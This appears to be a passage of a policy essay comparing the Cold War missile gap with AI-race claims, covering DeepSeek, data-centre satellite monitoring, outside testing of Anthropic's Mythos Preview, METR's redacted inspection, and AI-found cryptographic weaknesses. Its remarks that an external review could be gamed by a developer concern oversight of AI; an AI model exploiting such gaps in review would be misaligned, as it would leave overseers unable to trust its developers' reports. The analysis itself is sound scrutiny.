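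In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the AI race, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would let China "surge ahead". Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws made similar arguments, according to an article in Lawfare.

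The argument appeals to both parties. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell both talking about beating China. *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that two more Republicans, Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks, warned in June 2026 that China was eroding the American lead.

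People have also used the race to defend opposite policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites the danger of China getting powerful AI first when he argues for tighter controls on chip exports. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology. Even if everyone agreed on the size of the gap, they would still disagree about what to do.

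Whether safety rules would erase America's AI lead is a separate question from how large that lead is. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that proposed safety testing would cost about 1 per cent as much as training a model. This is a rough guess, based partly on conversations with people at AI companies, who said most of the burden would come from complexity, staffing and delay. But if it is roughly right, testing alone would not erase a lead of several months.

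None of this proves that China is far behind. A company that wants a contract may still be right about its rival, and the doubters have interests too. People who want stricter rules have a reason to believe that America's lead is large enough to allow them. During the missile gap debate, the Army had a budget to defend, but its low estimates of Soviet missiles were still among the most accurate.

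Outsiders can test any AI model on public sale, so Singh (2026) goes too far in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* by saying that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is winning, and that the numbers therefore come from people who profit from them. The description is fair for models that companies have not released.

### DeepSeek and the opposite mistake

People who have learned to distrust claims about a rival may also dismiss true ones. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, some people exaggerated what it had achieved and others wrongly dismissed it. DeepSeek reported that R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming, and it published the model's weights, so outsiders could run it.

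Within days of the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*). On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared that companies would need fewer of its chips.

They were reacting largely to a figure that DeepSeek had published a month earlier. In its technical report on V3, the model from which it developed R1, the company put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It stated plainly that this left out earlier research and experiments. Many people still compared the figure with the entire budgets of American companies, as if DeepSeek had caught up with OpenAI for less than $6 million.

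Others suspected that DeepSeek was hiding something. Wang, who had just taken out a newspaper advertisement urging President Trump to win "the AI War", said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips that it could not discuss because of export controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of that generation, though not all of the most powerful kind, and had spent more than $500 million on chips over the years. These claims did not contradict the figure for V3, because a company can own many chips and train one model on 2,048 of them, as DeepSeek said it had.

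Later evidence supported DeepSeek's narrow claims better than the conclusions people drew from them. In September 2025 *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1, which put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000. R1 cost $294,000 if one counts only the last stage of training, about $5.9 million if one counts both stages, and more than $500 million if one counts the company's chips. Only the $500 million figure is at all comparable with the budget of an American AI company.

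As a competitor, Amodei had reasons to play down DeepSeek, but his assessment in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) was fairly balanced. He wrote that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older and cost a good deal less, though the saving was much smaller than people had suggested. R1 was closer to the frontier, since it appeared only about four months after the first public version of o1. But OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3, that it had not yet released. DeepSeek had not taken the lead, but it had nearly caught up with the publicly available models, which was impressive for a company with limited access to chips.

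Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said R1 showed that the president had been right to revoke the Biden administration's order on AI, which Sacks said had "hamstrung" American companies. R1 was good evidence that the competition was close, but it could not show that the order had slowed American companies, which were still ahead.

Some people also dismissed R1 as a copy of OpenAI's work because they suspected distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. DeepSeek denied that it had deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained text written by AI. Other Chinese developers have since come under the same suspicion, and CNAS (2026), an American think tank, describes distillation as a way for them to get around their shortage of chips. The official in the Stanford discussion said that distillation keeps a company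 behind the frontier. That is a reason to doubt that a company that copies will soon take the lead, but the capability it has copied is still real. The Soviet atomic bomb worked, even though Soviet spies had stolen many of the secrets of the American one.

A rival can be dangerous even when it is well behind. *Red Lines*, a CNAS report on seven Chinese developers, recommends judging their systems by what they can do, "not just how far behind they are". It finds that the systems can already contribute meaningfully to cyberattacks. Similarly, the Soviet missiles aimed at Europe in 1961 were a real threat even though Khrushchev was behind in ICBMs.

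### Where the comparison fails

Software is much easier to copy than a missile. A spy who stole the plans of the R-7 would still have needed factories and years of work, whereas someone who stole a model's weights could run it as soon as they had enough chips. The Lawfare article on the race calls AI knowledge "leaky" because developers rapidly copy and distil it. A follower can therefore close a lead in models, though not a lead in chips, without doing the same research.

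AI leads also change much faster than missile leads did. The Soviets needed about 18 months to build a launch site, so an accurate count stayed useful for some time. A three-month lead in AI may be gone before outsiders have finished measuring it. Bluffing is also safer in AI because a bluff may only need to last a few months, while Khrushchev would have had to keep his going for years. If a company three months behind falsely claims to have caught up, and the chance of exposure is 10 per cent a month, the bluff has a 73 per cent chance of lasting three months. By then the company may have reached the level it claimed.

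A short lead might matter far more in AI than in missiles. Rendall and colleagues discuss the possibility that AI systems will speed up AI research so much that one country quickly gains a decisive advantage. They also note the view that espionage would soon erase that advantage. Nobody can say with confidence how much a three-month lead would matter until it is clearer whether either would happen.

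Companies as well as states hold secrets about what AI can do. Soviet leaders could check Gilpatric's speech against their own count of launchers, but a government today may not know what its own companies' unreleased models can do. Companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress to investors and to hide it from competitors. Unless outsiders can check a false claim, it could therefore mislead the company's own government as easily as a foreign one.

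Finally, analysts could roughly work out how many missiles it would take to destroy SAC's bases, but AI has no equivalent number. It has many uses, and the Lawfare article argues that competition in it has no finish line. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole because it is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, but they accept that there could be an arms race in its military uses. The missile gap is therefore a better guide to claims about a particular capability, such as breaking into a defended network, than to claims that one country is winning in AI.

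## What can expose a false AI claim, and what disclosure costs

Analysts could count Soviet missile bases in satellite photographs because a base was large, stayed in one place and had only one purpose. No single source of evidence can verify AI claims in the same way. Outsiders can photograph a data centre, estimate how many chips it holds and test any model sold to the public. But they can learn about an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access or publishes something the model has produced, or if information leaks.

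### Data centres from above

Companies train and run the most capable models in data centres that can use as much electricity as a small city, and anyone can buy satellite pictures of these sites. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a free database of them, announced in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By August 2026 Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia.

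Epoch AI's researchers work much as American photo interpreters did in 1961. According to Epoch's *Methodology*, they find sites through sources such as news stories, company announcements and social media posts. They then look for cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched pictures of the county, found freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Analysts had similarly recognised the missile base at Yur'ya because it resembled the pads at Tyuratam.

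The cooling equipment also gives a rough measure of power, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Researchers count the fans, measure them and compare them with manufacturers' specifications. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit document corresponds to about 212 megawatts.

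Most estimates are less exact. Epoch thinks that four in five of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. It estimates the number of chips at a site by dividing the site's power by the power each chip uses, plus an allowance for the rest of the equipment. If a site uses 100 megawatts, each chip uses 1,000 watts and the allowance is 74 per cent, the site holds about 57,000 chips. If the power figure is off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the true number could be anywhere from about 41,000 to 80,000.

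The type of chip can matter even more than the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site's power will rise by two-thirds, from 237 to 395 megawatts, by the third quarter of 2028, while its computing power will rise about four and a half times because newer chips do more work per watt. Someone who could see only the cooling towers would miss most of the growth in computing power.

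A photograph also can't show who is using the chips or what for. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this "speculative". AI companies rent much of their computing power from other firms, often under secret terms. Infrared pictures can help show whether a site is running, and *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes one such use, but the heat could come from bitcoin mining rather than AI.

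Power records help in judging future plans, but they can exaggerate them. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) mentions "phantom data centers", whose developers request electricity without firm plans to build. A company or country could inflate its apparent strength this way with little more than paperwork. Epoch guards against this by counting a planned site only after construction has started.

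Hidden sites are a harder problem. Epoch estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. The database may miss sites below 100 megawatts, and Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside. If a government spread a gigawatt over 20 small sites, each with a 10 per cent chance of discovery, outsiders would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one, but would find only two on average. They would probably learn that a hidden programme existed but badly underestimate its size.

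Permits are also harder to find in some countries than in the United States, so outsiders may know least about the sites that foreign governments most want to hide. Satellite pictures still help there. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on what one Huawei site shows about China's shortage of computing power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its method but not detailed instructions for reading the pictures, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies.

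### Chips that change hands

Analysts can also estimate computing power from chip sales. Epoch compares the number of chips manufacturers have sold with the number at known sites to estimate how much computing power it is missing. The CIA could not make a similar comparison for Soviet missiles in 1961 because it did not know how many the factories had produced.

Smuggling makes this evidence much less useful for comparing countries, because a smuggled chip is still in the manufacturer's sales total but may be recorded in the wrong country. For example, neither official sales figures nor DeepSeek's own account of its training could settle Alexandr Wang's claim that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Satellite pictures could in principle have tested the claim, since the chips would have needed buildings, electricity and cooling, but 50,000 chips would fit in a site small enough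 that Epoch might miss it.

Even an accurate chip count sets only an upper limit on what a developer can do. It could expose a government that claimed to be running millions of copies of a large model on too few chips, but not a false claim about how good the model was, because two companies with the same chips may differ greatly in skill.

### Testing the model itself

Outsiders can test claims about a released model directly. Open-weight models are the easiest to check because outsiders can run them on their own machines and repeat each other's tests. They test closed models through the developer's service, which the developer can change or withdraw.

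Tests are better at exposing exaggeration than concealment. A weak model rarely scores well on a new test whose answers its developer has not seen, but a strong model may score badly because the testers gave it poor tools or too little computing time.

Claims about Claude Mythos Preview were harder to check because most people could not use the model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was exceptionally good at hacking and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that it "smells overhyped". The complaint about access was fair, but the AI Security Institute, a British government body, was able to test the model. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*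 reports that the model improved on earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks that required many steps.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed all the public evidence its researchers could find. They separated finding a flaw in software from writing code that exploits it, two skills that Anthropic had mentioned together. They combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measured exploit writing, and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend. The plausible range was three to thirteen months, so the jump was almost certainly real, but its size was uncertain.

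They could establish less about finding flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. This is weaker evidence for Anthropic's claim than it looks, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, so the organisations were also searching much harder. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already examined, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

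The review also explains why some sceptics, who had read the published scores correctly, found little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some of the scores came from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others came from tests so easy for both models that neither could show an advantage.

Epoch's conclusion relied partly on information from the company it was checking. Its researchers took some scores from public leaderboards and the British institute, but others from documents by Anthropic and its competitors. The institute's own tests are therefore especially valuable, but they require the developer's consent. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute.

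### Letting an inspector in

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, got a much closer look at Anthropic's private work. Between August and October 2026, a small team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the work. The team studied performance data for released and unreleased models, computing use, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models.

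METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 times the old pace, which is almost no change, to 2.9 times. It fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. The team had other evidence for a figure near two, but readers cannot see most of it.

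Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Mythos, but otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration became clear only with the unreleased models. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

METR also compared its findings with a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public wording with the private version. In public, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators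 in that version. The public statement was accurate if that figure was right, but few readers would have guessed how close to two it was.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Khrushchev overstated his strength, but a company may prefer to understate its progress if a higher figure would bring new safety obligations or alarm the public. An inspector therefore has to look for both kinds of error.

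Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the inspectors had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions freely and say where they depended on missing material.

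Readers therefore have to trust METR, much as Gilpatric's audience had to trust him. Readers are in a weaker position than the Soviet leaders, who could compare his speech with their own missile count. Only Anthropic's competitors can do anything similar, by checking whether their own research has sped up as much.

METR showed some independence in May, when it publicly found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026), despite the risk of criticising a company it depends on for access. But in a post about its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR acknowledged that its practices at the time "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". General Twining had a similar problem in Moscow in 1956, when his Soviet hosts chose what he saw.

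A second reader with different interests could reduce this problem. In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December. She said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and she accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied that day in a letter of the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

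In 1959, Eisenhower could similarly have shown U-2 photographs to a few congressional leaders. The danger is a leak; the *Washington Post* had an outline of the secret Gaither report about six weeks after the panel delivered it. If a few people read the report behind METR's conclusion under supervision, the risk would be smaller, and their agreement would make the conclusion considerably easier to believe.

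### Results that anyone can check

Outsiders can sometimes check what a model has produced without seeing the model. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other was on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

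The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) why the HAWK claim was much easier to check than the AES claim. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret key and signs messages of their choice. The attack on AES was a subtler improvement in speed, which was harder to confirm just by running a program.

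A machine-checked proof can help with claims of that kind. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the earlier steps and the basic rules of logic. Readers don't have to trust the author or the AI that found the proof, because a proof with a missing step will fail the check.

They still have to check that the theorem means what its author claims, and Green warns that this often takes human experts. For instance, an author could correctly prove that an attack needs fewer steps than earlier ones, but define a "step" so broadly that it includes most of the work. The proof would pass even though the attack might be no faster.

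In Jervis's terms, a checked proof is an index of ability, because nobody can produce one for a false theorem by talking confidently. But it shows what the whole company can do. The proof looks the same whether the AI worked alone or a dozen mathematicians guided it, and whether it solved one problem in two or one in a thousand. To tell these cases apart, an outsider needs records of the failures or a fresh set of problems to give the model. A company that publishes no proofs may have some and be keeping them secret.

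A company can demonstrate some abilities without publishing the method. If it says it can forge a certain kind of digital signature, a doubter can choose a message and ask for a forgery. Anyone can check the result quickly, and a lucky guess is practically impossible. The forgery would do little to help someone repeat the attack, although it would show them that the attack was possible.

### Disclosing a conclusion and keeping the evidence

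Anthropic and OpenAI faced this choice in late 2026. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for quantum-resistant encryption. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

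Gilpatric, like the companies, announced a conclusion and withheld the evidence. The companies had a stronger reason to speak, because a warning about cryptography lets people start replacing vulnerable systems, which takes time, while Gilpatric's speech did not weaken the Soviet missile force. The companies said they were bringing forward the change in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

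That promise also makes the warning more believable. AI companies have an interest in announcing that their models can do remarkable things, and the public cannot check weaknesses that nobody has described. But moving large systems early costs money, and outsiders can partly verify the move, because anyone who connects to a server can see which encryption methods it accepts. It also helps that two competitors reported similar findings and that the government, which had worked closely with both, urged everyone to move faster.

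Disclosure may still help a rival. A foreign laboratory now knows that there are weaknesses to find and that AI can find them, which gives it good reason to start looking. With the dates, it might also have estimated roughly how advanced a model it needed, which is probably one reason the companies withheld them. But disclosure is less dangerous to a model than to a spy like Penkovsky, whom the Soviets could arrest. A rival can't take a model away from Anthropic by learning what it found, though a thief might try to copy it.

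A rival government might also respond by spending more on AI. The missile gap is only a limited guide to this risk, because the Soviets had begun most of their new bases before Gilpatric spoke. China already has reasons to build better models, and the announcement would give it another. The risk seems greater if the announcement is that one company is improving its models at twice the old pace, since a rival's natural response is to try to match that pace.

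Saying too little also caused alarm. The government had referred to the discoveries on 2 December, three days before the companies explained them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. People who hear that something is wrong with encryption, but not what, have to guess how bad it is. The companies could probably have prevented some of the alarm by publishing the same statement on the first day.

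The decision to warn people early was sound, because the companies could not expect to keep the secret for long. As they pointed out, American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. In Axelrod and Iliev's example, the owner of a secret should save it for fairly high stakes if it has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each year it goes unused. If that chance is only 30 per cent, by their formula the owner should use it at once. Here the best use was a warning, and the companies could withhold the methods until the vulnerable systems were gone.

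Anthropic has a weaker case for withholding METR's evidence from Byrne's committee than there is for withholding the details of a cryptographic attack, which could let criminals harm the public directly. The redacted evidence would mainly help other AI developers, and Anthropic could limit that help by sharing the evidence in confidence. Anthropic may be right that speeding up its competitors would be dangerous, but withholding the evidence would also protect its market position, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive counted.

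### Nearer to 1958 or to 1961?

In 1958 Khrushchev could bluff with little risk because the Americans could not see most of the places where missiles might be. By September 1961 he was very likely to be caught. For someone making a false claim about AI, the risk of being caught depends mainly on what the claim is about.

| Subject of the false claim | How outsiders could expose it | Chance of exposure |
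|---|---|---|
| A released model | Test it | High, often within days |
| A very large data centre | Satellite pictures and permits | High |
| A country's total computing power | Chip sales and known sites | Moderate |
| An unreleased model | Inspection, a leak or a later release | Low until release |
| The pace of a company's research | Inspection | Low without the company's consent |

In the earlier model of Khrushchev's bluff, a false claim was worthwhile if the chance of public exposure was below one third. Suppose outsiders have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a false claim about a released model, and a 95 per cent chance of publishing what they find. The chance of exposure is then about 90 per cent, so the claim is not worthwhile. For an unreleased model, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that an inspector discovers the truth and a 50 per cent chance that the developer allows publication.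 The chance of exposure is then 15 per cent, so the false claim is worthwhile.

These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases is real. A false claim about a model on public sale is more likely to be exposed than a false Soviet missile claim was even in 1961, because outsiders can test the model itself, while in 1961 they could only photograph launch sites. For unreleased models, the chance of exposure is closer to what it was in 1958. The claims that matter most to governments, such as how fast AI is improving itself or whether it can break widely used encryption, now tend to be about unreleased models.

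A company that sells its models cannot bluff about them for long, because customers will try them. But a government that built a model for its own use would never have to release it. Other countries might find its data centres and estimate how many chips they hold, but they would still have to rely on the government's claims or on spies to learn what the model could do.
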